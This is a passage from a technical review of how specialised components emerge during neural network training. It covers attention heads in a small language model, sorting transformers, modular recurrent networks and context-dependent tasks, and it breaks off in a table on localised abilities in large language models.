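Hoogland and colleagues had earlier divided this model's training into five stages, using turning points in the whole network's LLC. The approximate step counts below come from Wang and colleagues and from a later study of the same model, *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learns common pairs of tokens |
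| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learns longer phrases, including phrases with gaps |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,500 | Induction heads begin to form |
| 5 | 17,500–50,000 | Hoogland and colleagues identified no main change |

The heads' refined LLC curves started out similar and gradually separated. By the end of training, two heads in the first layer (0:1 and 0:4) attended mainly to the previous token, and one (0:5) to the current token. Two heads in the second layer (1:6 and 1:7) had become induction heads, which continue sequences that have already appeared in the text. Wang and colleagues call the other eleven *multigram heads*, because removing them mostly harms the prediction of common token sequences. Some of these had fairly narrow roles. Head 1:5 closed brackets and quotation marks, and head 1:3 completed constructions such as "neither … nor".

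When a clustering algorithm grouped the heads by their LLC curves alone, the groups largely matched these roles, even though the LLC contains no direct information about what a head does. The grouping still depended partly on the researchers' judgment, because they chose the number of groups by eye. The standard measures of cluster quality didn't work well with only eight curves per layer. With two groups in the first layer, the algorithm put one multigram head, 0:0, together with the previous-token and current-token heads.

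A head may also be less specialised than its role label suggests. To find a head's role, the researchers replaced its output with its average output, took the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most and checked which kind of pattern explained the largest share of them. For head 1:5, bracket-like patterns explained 98%. For head 0:7 they explained only 23.4%, and the researchers had to inspect many of the remaining tokens by hand. The label describes where a head matters most, but doesn't rule out many smaller effects elsewhere.

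In the second layer, the multigram heads that had memorised more phrases tended to have higher LLCs. The induction heads and the bracket-closing head had low LLCs. A general rule for copying or matching apparently takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

### Induction heads and how they form

Suppose a text mentions "Mr Okafor" and later contains "Mr" again. An induction head helps the model to predict "Okafor", even if that name never appeared in training. It needs another head to do this. At the first mention, a previous-token head in an earlier layer records at the position of "Okafor" that the token before it was "Mr". When "Mr" appears again, the induction head searches for positions with that record, attends to "Okafor" and raises its probability. (A real tokeniser might split the name into pieces, but the principle is the same.)

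A network with one attention layer can't form this circuit, because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. Kendiukhov reports that Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers in 2022 and found an abrupt increase in the benefit of having more context in all those with more than one layer. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, the benefit rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats. Induction heads formed at the same time.

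The small model reached the transition after fewer tokens. It trained on batches of 100 passages of up to 1,024 tokens each, so its fourth stage began after at most 0.9 billion tokens and ended after at most 1.8 billion. The transition therefore doesn't seem to occur at the same number of tokens in every setup.

The parts of the circuit also began to connect before the model made much use of them. Researchers can estimate from the weights how strongly one head reads from another's output. According to *Embryology of a Language Model*, this connection between the previous-token and induction heads strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, while most of the improvement in predicting repeated text came after step 8,500. This loosely resembles the finding that connectivity in children's brains can predict later specialisation, but the comparison is an inference. In the network, the connection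 is part of the mechanism itself, so its early growth may be the first stage of building that mechanism.

An apparently single transition can also consist of several smaller ones. Wang and colleagues removed each induction head in turn at successive checkpoints and found that head 1:7 had formed several thousand steps before head 1:6. At the end of training, the two heads had almost the same local learning coefficient on ordinary text, but 1:6 had a much higher one on code. The tokens whose predictions worsened most when 1:6 was removed involved more punctuation and special characters, so 1:6 seems to have specialised partly in repetitions in code.

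Two of the four networks that the researchers trained with this design developed only one induction head, so the second head is optional, at least in a model of this size. The two heads share a mechanism, but the difference on code suggests that neither is an exact substitute for the other.

### Heads that change roles

Several heads in the small model ended up with roles that were not part of their earlier ones, so heads do not specialise only by narrowing. Wang and colleagues found that heads 0:1 and 0:4, which later became previous-token heads, behaved like simple phrase-memorising heads at step 8,500. Head 0:0 spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, but by the end of training it was an ordinary multigram head.

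Some functions moved from one head to another. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", and head 1:0 seemed to play no part. By the end of training, head 1:0 had taken over these phrases, and head 0:0 predicted "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago" or "archipelago". Head 0:7 at first completed words like "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", but later it handled mostly brackets. Head 1:1 took over its role in completing comparisons such as "more … than".

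The lists behind these examples contain only the tokens each head affected most. A word could drop off a list because the head no longer helped to predict it, or because the head now mattered even more for other tokens. To check whether the heads had actually lost information, the researchers measured the LLC on predictions made by a separate network with one attention layer, which can learn only fairly simple phrases. From about the third stage onwards, the small model's heads held less information about these phrases relative to the full training text, and the drop was especially large in the multigram heads of the first layer.

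The researchers suspected that the first layer's multigram heads had begun to supply information to the second layer. To test this, they used artificial sentences containing brackets. They replaced the multigram heads' outputs with their averages and recorded the resulting output of head 1:5, the bracket-closing head. They then inserted that output into an otherwise normal run, so that any change in the loss reflected only the multigram heads' effect on 1:5. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when the multigram heads seemed to change roles. On simple brackets, there was an effect in the fourth stage, but little of it remained by the end.

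Wang and colleagues call this arrangement the *multigram circuit*. Heads in both layers first memorised simple phrases independently. Later, the first layer's heads handled fewer of these phrases and began to support the second layer's processing of more complex patterns. Consistent with this, their connections to the second layer's multigram heads weakened in the second stage and strengthened again in the fourth. But the bracket test involved only one receiving head in one network, so it is better evidence that such cooperation can develop than that it usually does.

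This history fits only part of the developmental account. The components' roles did depend on exchanges between them, as interactive specialisation predicts. But several heads acquired a new role instead of keeping part of the old one, and the second layer took over work the first had already learned to do.

Wang and colleagues found that the LLCs of many heads rose quickly and later fell. They liken this to the growth and pruning of connections in the brain, and to critical periods. The patterns are similar, but Wang and colleagues did not interrupt training to see whether doing so would cause permanent damage, so the similarity is not evidence that these heads had critical periods.

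### How each head responds to each token

The refined LLC gives one number for a head on a whole set of texts. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a finer measure, the *susceptibility*, which gives a number for each head on each token. It describes how a head would respond if that token became slightly more common in that context. For a head C and a token y that follows the context x, the formula is

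χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L].

L is the loss on all text, and ℓ is the loss on this token. φ is the rise in L when only the weights of C change. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose three small disturbances to a head raise the overall loss L by 1, 2 and 3 units, and raise the loss ℓ on one token by 2, 4 and 6. Then ℓ − L rises by 1, 2 and 3. Its covariance with φ is about 0.67, so the susceptibility is −0.67. The disturbances raise the loss on this token more than average, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this *expression*. If the same disturbances lowered the loss on another token by 1, 2 and 3 units, the susceptibility would be +1.33. The head would then seem to hinder the prediction of that token, which they call *suppression*.

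This brings susceptibility closer to function than a record of activity is, but it doesn't measure causal necessity. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and the rise in its loss when they ablated a head. They take this as a sign that susceptibility adds new information, but it also means researchers can't use susceptibility to predict what removing a head would do.

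*Embryology of a Language Model* calculates the susceptibilities of all 16 heads for 260,000 tokens at several checkpoints, then identifies the main patterns in how these responses vary from token to token. At step 900, a single pattern, in which the heads tended to express the same tokens, accounted for 98.81% of the variation. By the end of training, its share had fallen to 95.19%. The remaining variation, which distinguishes the heads' responses from one another, had therefore grown fourfold, from about 1.2% of the total to 4.8%.

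These figures are the best support in this model for the idea that heads start out with broad, similar responses. The later differences were small by this measure, since most of the variation in the finished network was still common to all the heads. The specialised roles appeared as departures from this common variation.

The second-largest pattern accounted for 2.6% of the variation and was closely related to the induction circuit. Its share of the variation among repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads formed.

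### A function without a head of its own

The researchers also turned the susceptibilities into maps with UMAP, a method designed to place tokens with similar responses close together. The finished map was long and thin, and tokens of the same kind, such as numbers or word endings, tended to form bands. A group of spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces stuck out from the main body, and the researchers named it the *spacing fin*. Tokens further out in the fin tended to follow more spaces, up to several hundred.

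By step 9,000 this group had separated from the other tokens, and it later rejoined them. The researchers suggest that the model had developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads. They found that the heads respond differently as a run of spaces gets longer. But the next space also becomes easier to predict as the run lengthens, and a model might respond to that without counting. They did not identify a mechanism or test one by ablation.

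UMAP can distort distances and show clusters that aren't in the data, so the researchers varied its main setting widely and discarded any feature that did not appear every time. The fin appeared at every setting but not in a plot of the three largest patterns in the same data, which suggests that it depends on smaller ones. The importance of spaces may also be partly due to the model's tokeniser, which often treats a space as a token by itself.

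If the researchers' interpretation is right, a function can develop in a recognisable way during training even though no head specialises in it. Tracking individual heads or searching for a single responsible head would miss such a function.

### The same roles in different heads

The four networks had the same design and the same training distribution, but they started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. *Embryology of a Language Model* lists which heads took on the main roles in each:

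| Network | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

In every network, previous-token heads are in the first layer and induction heads are in the second, as the circuit requires. Within a layer, the design doesn't favour any head over another, and different heads perform these roles in different networks. A few matches, such as head 1:6 in networks 1 and 3, are expected by chance.

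Developmental theorists say that the brain's wiring and small initial biases together determine where a function develops. In these networks, we can infer that the wiring determines which layer a function develops in, and that chance differences in the starting weights or the order of the data determine which head. The experiment can't separate the effects of starting weights and data order, because both differed between networks.

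The overall organisation was much more consistent. All four maps had a similar shape, with the same kinds of token in similar places, and all had a spacing fin. The clusters that Wang and colleagues fitted to the first network's LLC curves also sorted most of the heads in the other three correctly. But the networks developed somewhat differently. The spacing tokens separated from the rest only in networks 1 and 2, and some networks skipped the third stage, in which the LLC of the whole network falls.

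The networks with two induction heads are also the ones with two previous-token heads. This might mean the heads tend to form in pairs, though four networks are too few to tell.

### How data divide the work of sorting

If the same training distribution leads to similar organisation, changing the distribution should be able to change the organisation. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) tested this in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* by training transformers with one layer and two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. To continue a sorted list, a head has to find the smallest number in the original list that is larger than the current one and copy it.

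With randomly chosen lists, the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list was about 4.7. Both heads first learned to copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, one head copied some ranges and the other copied the rest. The researchers call this *vocabulary-splitting*.

When lists with wide gaps were removed until the average gap was about 2.2, the two heads at first divided the numbers in the same way. Then one head's ranges shrank as the other took them over. Once the first head had almost nothing left to copy, it began attending to the same numbers as the other head but lowering their scores, while the other head copied the entire range. This is *copy-suppression*, which other researchers had already found in GPT-2.

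The outcome depended on the spread of the gaps as well as their average. When the averages were similar, the least varied gaps led to one head performing nearly all of the task, more varied gaps led to copy-suppression, and the most varied led to vocabulary-splitting. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that one head is enough when the data are simple, and that weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, then reduces the other head to a minor role. Vocabulary-splitting also occurred without weight decay, although less cleanly.

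The average gap between numbers in a list affected how finely the heads divided the numbers. If the current number is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15, the head must attend more to 12 than to 15. When numbers are closer together, attention has to fall more steeply from one number to the next to tell them apart. Attention can fall more steeply if the head covers a shorter range, and smaller gaps did lead to shorter ranges. The steepness multiplied by the average gap stayed nearly constant as the gap varied more than tenfold.

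This is stronger evidence than the language model's checkpoints, because the researchers changed the data and saw the roles change. Several of their methods changed the average and the spread of the gaps at the same time, so the exact contribution of each is less certain.

The order of the data also mattered. Further training on lists with small gaps could move a network from splitting the numbers to copy-suppression, but networks that had already reached copy-suppression did not go back when trained further on ordinary lists. Two networks trained on the same two kinds of list in opposite orders can therefore divide the work differently. The researchers link this to the lower LLC of copy-suppression, which suggests a broad region of good solutions that training does not easily leave.

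The copy-suppressing head had a clear role but contributed little to the model's performance. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the head's output with its average value, accuracy did not change and the loss rose only slightly. The head mainly made correct predictions a little more confident.

### Did competition cause the differences?

The sorting network that developed copy-suppression looks very much like a case of competition. Two heads began with overlapping roles, then one head's role expanded while the other's shrank and became marginal. Update competition would explain this, because when one head already copies a number correctly, little error remains to train the other.

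Weight decay complicates the explanation because it can shrink a head that contributes little, whether or not another head is taking over its function. The two heads could also be cooperating, since separate ranges let both distinguish close numbers better. In that case, they would divide the numbers because doing so works well, and neither would need an early lead. Urdshals and Urdshals found that the LLC fell when the heads divided the numbers, which they interpreted as a move to a simpler solution. However, the LLC also fell slightly in a network with only one head, where the numbers could not be divided between heads.

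That one-head network removes the competing head entirely, but it doesn't provide the missing test. A single head has to handle every number, so under any theory its role would be broader than that of either head in a divided pair. Disabling one of several overlapping heads partway through training would be more informative. Urdshals and Urdshals trained networks with three and four heads. Two of the heads still divided the numbers, while the additional ones either copied or suppressed the whole range, so having more possible competitors did not divide the work more finely.

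The two induction heads in the language model raise the same difficulty. Head 1:7 formed first, and head 1:6 came to matter more for code. Perhaps 1:7 had already removed most of the error on ordinary repetitions, leaving the less common ones in code. But those may take longer to learn, in which case a head that specialised in them would form late even without 1:7. Disabling 1:7 early in training could separate these explanations. If 1:7 had narrowed the role of 1:6, then 1:6 should now handle ordinary repetitions and might form sooner. If the patterns in code are just slow to learn, 1:6 should form at about the same time as before and still matter more for code.

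## When do tasks, data and wiring produce specialised components?

When Urdshals and Urdshals changed the lists that their networks had to sort, the attention heads divided the numbers differently. Experiments on other small networks vary the wiring, the number of neurons and the tasks. Components tend to specialise when their inputs vary separately, when tasks call for conflicting responses, and when neurons or connections are scarce. But none of these conditions produces specialisation in every network, and scarcity can also make functions share neurons.

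### How sparse must the wiring be?

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two densely connected modules. The modules are recurrent, meaning that their activity at one step feeds back into them at the next, and each network runs for two to five steps. It receives images of two handwritten digits and has to identify one of them if both are odd or both are even, and the other if not. In the basic design, each module receives one digit and has its own output. A module could therefore do its share by recognising its own digit and receiving a single bit about whether the other is odd or even.

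The first version of the paper, from 2021, used modules of 100 neurons. On two of its three measures, specialisation rose only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between the modules remained, which corresponds to a Q above 0.49 (the maximum is 0.5). The title, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, presented sparse wiring as the cause. The final version uses modules of 25 neurons and revised measures, and also varies the data, module size and the timing of communication between modules. Specialisation still rose sharply only near the maximum Q, now on all three measures, and it was weak even when Q exceeded 0.4. But the final version treats sparse wiring as one influence among several, and its main conclusion is that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialisation.

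Even at a Q of 0.4, which sounds strongly modular, a network of this size keeps about 11% of the possible cross-connections, or 69 in each direction. Identifying a digit takes only about 3.3 bits, and each connection carries a number that can take many values. This suggests that 69 connections are more than enough to transmit the whole digit, so the wiring does not limit a module to information about its own digit.

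Béna and Goodman mostly measure specialisation by training probes on the finished network to identify each digit from one module's activity. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so they rescale each accuracy to run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect:

score = (accuracy − 0.1) ÷ 0.9.

If module A scores a₀ and a₁ on the two digits, and module B scores b₀ and b₁, then

specialisation = |(a₀ − a₁) − (b₀ − b₁)| ÷ 2.

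Suppose a probe of A identifies the first digit 91% of the time and the second 37% of the time, and a probe of B does the reverse. Each scores 0.9 on one digit and 0.3 on the other, so specialisation is 0.6. If B became equally good at both digits, scoring 0.9 on each, specialisation would fall to 0.3 even though A had not changed.

In networks with separate outputs, one module often came to make the decisions while the other supplied it with context. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so measured specialisation was low. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that deciding and supplying context could count as different functions.

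For their ablation measure, they train a new classifier to read both digits from the two modules together, then silence one module and see which digit the classifier can no longer identify. This locates information about each digit, but it doesn't show which module the network's original output depends on.

Modules also specialised more when they fed a single shared output than when they had separate outputs, and they did so without extreme scarcity. With separate outputs, the more confident module determined the answer, which Thomas and Richardson call output competition. Béna and Goodman think the shared output coordinates the modules. The result agrees with Thomas and Richardson's past-tense networks, whose two routes specialised when they learned jointly from a shared error and became redundant when they competed only over the answer. Neither paper makes this comparison, and the networks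 differ in many other ways.

### Inputs that vary separately

Béna and Goodman also varied how often the two digits were the same. The more strongly the digits were correlated, the less the modules specialised, because recognising one digit then provided a good deal of information about the other. Modules specialised more when the two inputs were letters from separate parts of the alphabet, so that learning to recognise one helped less with recognising the other.

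*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) develops a theory in which the range of the data determines whether neurons separate two quantities or mix them. Roughly, the outcome depends on whether both quantities can reach their extremes at the same time, so correlation may not be quite the right way to describe when components specialise.

Neurons in the brain can't have negative activity, and higher activity uses more energy. For example, if two quantities each vary between −1 and 1, a neuron that represents one of them has to add a constant of 1 to avoid negative activity. A mixed neuron, which represents their sum, has to add 2 if both can be −1 together. But if the sum never falls below −1, a constant of 1 is enough, and the mixed neuron uses relatively little energy. If two correlated quantities still sometimes reach −1 together, the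 correlation alone gives no reason to mix them.

The paper tests its predictions in non-linear networks and applies them to recordings from the entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. Experiments there had produced seemingly conflicting results about whether the same neurons represent location and reward, which the theory explains by differences in range. Both accounts would predict little specialisation if Béna and Goodman's two digits were always equal, but their predictions would differ if the digits were correlated and still occurred in every combination.

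Wiring can also separate the inputs. Béna and Goodman's modules specialised much more when each received only its own digit than when each received both digits. This resembles the developmental argument that auditory areas specialise in sound partly because they receive input from the ears.

Separate streams can also specialise when training starts from random weights. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained image-recognition networks with parallel streams throughout their convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image. In most of the trained networks, colour and shape information ended up in different streams.

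The recognition tasks did not divide as cleanly between the streams. Deleting the colour stream made the networks worse at recognising animate things, while deleting the shape stream made them worse at recognising both animate and inanimate things, so the results don't show a double dissociation between the two kinds of object. The streams had specialised in colour and shape, and recognising animate things apparently used both.

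### Why scarcity can separate functions or mix them

When both of Béna and Goodman's modules received both digits, the wiring no longer favoured a particular digit in either module. Specialisation was lower overall and now depended mainly on the number of neurons in each module. It appeared when the modules were too small for either to recognise both digits alone. Adding a bottleneck of five neurons just before the output also increased specialisation, perhaps because the modules then had to do work that the output layer could otherwise have done.

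In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a shortage of dimensions had the opposite effect and made features share them. An invented example shows how capacity and sparsity together determine whether features share dimensions or stay separate.

Suppose a network has to store and reproduce two features, x₁ and x₂, each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With two neurons, the network can store each feature in its own neuron and make no errors. With only one neuron, it could store x₁ and always output 0 for x₂. This produces a squared error of 1 whenever x₂ is 1, or p on average.

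Alternatively, the features could share the neuron by using opposite signs:

h = x₁ − x₂, with outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

If only one feature is present, the network reproduces both values correctly. If both are present, they cancel and the network loses both, for an error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². Sharing is better than dropping x₂ when 2p² is less than p, which is true when p is below ½.

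| Probability of each feature | Error if x₂ is dropped | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Whether sharing is better than dropping x₂ also depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on x₂ count only k times as much as errors on x₁, dropping x₂ adds kp to the loss and sharing adds (1 + k)p². Sharing then gives a lower loss only when p is below k ÷ (1 + k). This threshold is 0.5 when the features are equally important and 0.2 when k = 0.25. A less important feature has to be rarer for sharing to be better, because sharing also causes errors on the more important one.

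The example suggests why scarcity has different effects in the two sets of experiments. In Béna and Goodman's task, both digits are present on every trial, so a module handling both would never benefit from one being absent. Elhage and colleagues' features can share a dimension because they rarely occur together. If this is right, scarce capacity should favour specialised components for things that regularly occur together and shared components for things that don't.

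The two studies also examine specialisation at different scales, modules and individual neurons. A module could specialise in one digit while each of its neurons responded to several features of that digit. Shrinking a network might therefore make its modules easier to tell apart but its individual neurons harder to interpret.

### Tasks that need different answers

Dailey and Cottrell supplied two experts and a gate in their work on faces and objects. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, looked for the same split in ordinary deep vision networks, which have no ready-made experts. Networks trained to recognise objects did poorly at recognising faces, and networks trained on faces did poorly at recognising objects, so the features useful for one task did not suit the other well. A network trained on both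 tasks developed largely separate systems for them.

Ablation supported this conclusion. Removing the filters most important for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing the filters most important for objects did the reverse. Other categories separated to varying degrees. Dobs and colleagues conclude that training can lead to specialisation without built-in biases for particular tasks, and conjecture that the same holds for brains.

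Specialised components may form without separate tasks, however. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* examines networks trained without category labels to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. Units selective for faces still formed. When the researchers silenced these units, recognition tended to fall most for the kinds of image that had activated them most (correlation −0.61).

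A correlation of that size accounts for about 37% of the variation in damage, so selectivity was a useful but far from complete guide to what the units contributed in this network. The researchers also silenced face-selective units in only the first five layers and found that the sixth layer responded much less to faces, relative to other categories. This is evidence that the selective units in successive layers form a connected pathway. It also suggests that the structure of the images can be enough to separate faces from other things, even when no task requires it.

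In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) varied the demands more systematically. Their example is a shopper who picks ripe fruit to eat now but less ripe fruit for later in the week. The right answer for the same banana differs between the two contexts, and no weighted sum of ripeness and context can give both answers.

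To see why, let ripeness r and context c each be 0 or 1, with c = 1 meaning "for later". The output should be "yes" when (r, c) is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and "no" when it is (0, 0) or (1, 1). A simple classifier multiplies r and c by weights, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold t. The two "yes" cases require each weight to be greater than t. The sum for (0, 0) is 0, so t can't be negative. The sum of the two weights is therefore also greater than t, and the classifier wrongly outputs "yes" for (1, 1).

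Two hidden units solve the problem:

unit 1 = ReLU(r − c) and unit 2 = ReLU(c − r).

Unit 1 is active only for ripe fruit now, and unit 2 only for unripe fruit later. Adding them gives the right answer in every case. Johnston and Fusi call this *explicit modularity*, because different neurons are active in different contexts.

They trained networks with one hidden layer to perform between 1 and 20 such tasks. The inputs typically described three features relevant to the decisions, four irrelevant features and two contexts. In the simplest version, each feature varied along its own dimension of the input. The hidden units then formed separate groups for the two contexts, whether the network learned one task or ten.

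The researchers then mixed the input features, so that an input unit might respond only to a particular combination, such as a large ripe fruit in the first context. Beyond a critical amount of mixing, explicit modularity disappeared, because a weighted sum of mixed inputs can already solve the tasks without the hidden layer separating the contexts. Separable inputs therefore favour specialised neurons here, as they do in Béna and Goodman's networks, but for a different reason. Each feature is easy to read off by itself, but the network has to combine it with the context.

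The transition depended on a rather lenient criterion. In the map of the boundary between solution types, a network counts as explicitly modular if more than 5% of its hidden units are active in only one context.

Johnston and Fusi attribute the transition to competition between two ways of learning. They split each input into a simple part and a mixed part and trained a separate network on each. They argue that explicit modularity emerges when the simple part allows faster learning, because a solution with a small early lead tends to dominate. In this account, possible solutions for the whole layer compete, whereas developmental theories describe competition between components.

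The number of tasks had a different effect. For example, a network might see fruit that varies in ripeness and size, and its first task might be to select ripe fruit in one context and unripe fruit in the other. The network could give each context its own group of neurons, or it could give ripe and unripe fruit separate groups. The second division works because, once ripeness is fixed, the answer depends only on the context. Suppose a second task is to select large fruit in one context and small fruit in the other. Dividing the neurons by ripeness now fails, because the group for ripe fruit would still have to combine size with context. Dividing them by context works for both tasks, and for any further task that a weighted sum can solve within each context.

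More tasks therefore leave fewer alternatives to dividing the network by context. Consistent with this, even networks with strongly mixed inputs began to separate the contexts once they had enough tasks, although not by using separate neurons. Only networks with few tasks and strongly mixed inputs showed no such separation.

The modular networks learned new contexts faster than the unstructured networks when these were related to old ones, but more slowly when they were unrelated. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) extends the account from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour more generally, but keeps the condition that explicit modules form only when the input has few dimensions.

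The same task can also lead to different components depending on a network's starting weights. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained networks on context-dependent tasks. Networks with small (low-variance) starting weights learned structured representations that favoured the relevant features, while those with large ones relied on random combinations of their inputs. Activity in the frontal and parietal areas of people who learned similar tasks resembled that of the networks with small weights. Saxe and colleagues' shared pathways also dominated only when the weights started small.

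When tasks overlap, components may specialise in the steps that the tasks share. Neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 units to perform 20 tasks like those they give laboratory animals, such as remembering a direction, comparing two stimuli or responding away from a target. They measured how much each unit's activity varied across the conditions of each task, then grouped units with similar profiles. One network had about 15 clusters. Ablating one cluster mainly impaired tasks that required a response away from the target, and ablating each of two others mainly impaired decisions about a single type of stimulus. Another cluster served both working-memory tasks and simple decisions.

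The design of the units mattered at least as much as the tasks. Across 256 combinations of settings, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest that the clustering method allowed. Most networks developed more than five clusters when their units used ReLU or a similar activation function with no upper limit. When the function levelled off at high inputs, about 80% of networks had only two clusters. The researchers could not explain this difference.

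Networks that learned several tasks one after another, with a technique that protects earlier learning, developed more mixed responses. This suggests that the training regime affects which components form, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order because the training technique also changed.

### Why structure and function come apart

Johnston and Fusi's networks had a single hidden layer that was not wired into groups, and Dobs and colleagues did not build in separate parts for faces and objects, yet a division of labour emerged in both cases. Béna and Goodman's networks were wired into groups but often did not divide the labour. Structural modularity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for functional modularity. It limits how much information can pass between groups, but unless the limit is severe, the task and the distribution of the data determine how the groups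 use that capacity.

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* studies networks designed to solve new problems by recombining modules. The design guarantees that the modules can work together, but not that each will specialise in a useful part of the problem. The paper analyses how simple linear modules learn and concludes that specialisation is difficult to achieve, but that this kind of generalisation requires a modular architecture.

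A task may make a trained network's wiring modular even if nobody imposes modularity or adds a penalty to the loss to encourage it. *Bottlenecks, Modularity, and the Neural Control of Behavior* describes networks that translate commands into patterns of output through a small hidden layer. When the required outputs fell into groups, the learned weights became modular. Grouped outputs were also easier to learn. When the outputs were highly modular, the hidden layer could stay at about the same fraction of the output size as the network grew, whereas larger networks with weakly grouped outputs needed a larger fraction.

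Functions can also be separate without occupying separate neurons. Johnston and Fusi call this *implicit modularity*, and it is how their networks separated the contexts when they had mixed inputs and many tasks. Suppose a network needs a quantity x in context 1 and a quantity y in context 2. With explicit modularity, one neuron would carry x and be silent in context 2, and another would carry y and be silent in context 1. Rotating that arrangement by 45 degrees gives these activities:

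| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 0.71x | 0.71x |
| Context 2 | −0.71y | 0.71y |

A later layer can recover x by adding the two activities and multiplying the sum by 0.71, and y by subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 2 and multiplying the difference by 0.71. The functions interfere no more than before, but setting either neuron to zero cuts both x and y in half, so someone who ablated single neurons would conclude that neither was specialised. Removing the average of the two activities from both neurons would eliminate x and leave y intact. Finding a specialised component in such a network therefore depends on searching for directions that combine several neurons rather than for single neurons.

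The degree of specialisation can also depend on when it is measured. Béna and Goodman tracked specialisation at every time step in networks whose modules received separate digits and shared an output. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. It then stayed at that lower level if the images were constant, but kept falling if they were noisy, because each step brought new information worth exchanging.

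In a further test, the two digits appeared at random times. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it. Once the second appeared, each module specialised in its own digit, and then specialisation declined. These changes happened within a single trial, with the weights fixed. This suggests that an ablation late in the trial could make a module look general even though it was specialised a few steps earlier.

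## How localised are abilities in finished language models?

The designer of a small network decides which tasks it learns and how much they have in common, but a large language model learns from an enormous mixture of text, so researchers have to decide afterwards which abilities to look for. Two studies from August 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. Han and colleagues argue that language models divide their neurons among a few broad abilities, much as the human brain does. Armstrong and colleagues found specialised neurons for languages and computer code but none for academic subjects. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups categorised abilities and measured specialisation differently.

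### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues chose four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object would float, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone would feel after losing a competition. They assigned tasks to domains using what neuroscientists know about each network, and they acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner.

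They ran the tasks on six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of slightly different questions with different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

### How many neurons do related tasks share?

In Han and colleagues' data, the sets of important neurons for two tasks in the same domain had an average raw overlap (Jaccard index) of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. These overlaps are about 260 and 60 times what would be expected if the neurons were chosen at random. Both multiples are probably somewhat too high, because the important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance.

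An overlap of 12.9% means that a typical pair of tasks in the same domain shares less than a quarter of its most important neurons. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share a fraction 2J ÷ (1 + J) of their members, which is about 23% within a domain and 6% across domains. Some of the difference between tasks may be noise in the ranking. Selecting two sets for the same task from separate halves of its examples would show how much, because any difference between those sets would be noise.

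The separation also depends on how many neurons each set contains. The chance levels in this table come from the formula for random sets, and the other figures from Han and colleagues:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

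Tasks in the same domain overlap 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains when the sets are smallest, but only 1.4 times as much when they are largest. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only about a quarter of the 10.2% in the last row. The specialised neurons therefore seem to be a small group at the top of each ranking, while tasks from every domain share many of the neurons below them.

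### What happens when those neurons are disabled?

Han and colleagues then used counterfactual ablation to disable each task's set while the model performed a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The results varied considerably between domains:

| Domain | Overlap within / across domains | Loss on its own tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss on its own tasks from disabling other domains' neurons |
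|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
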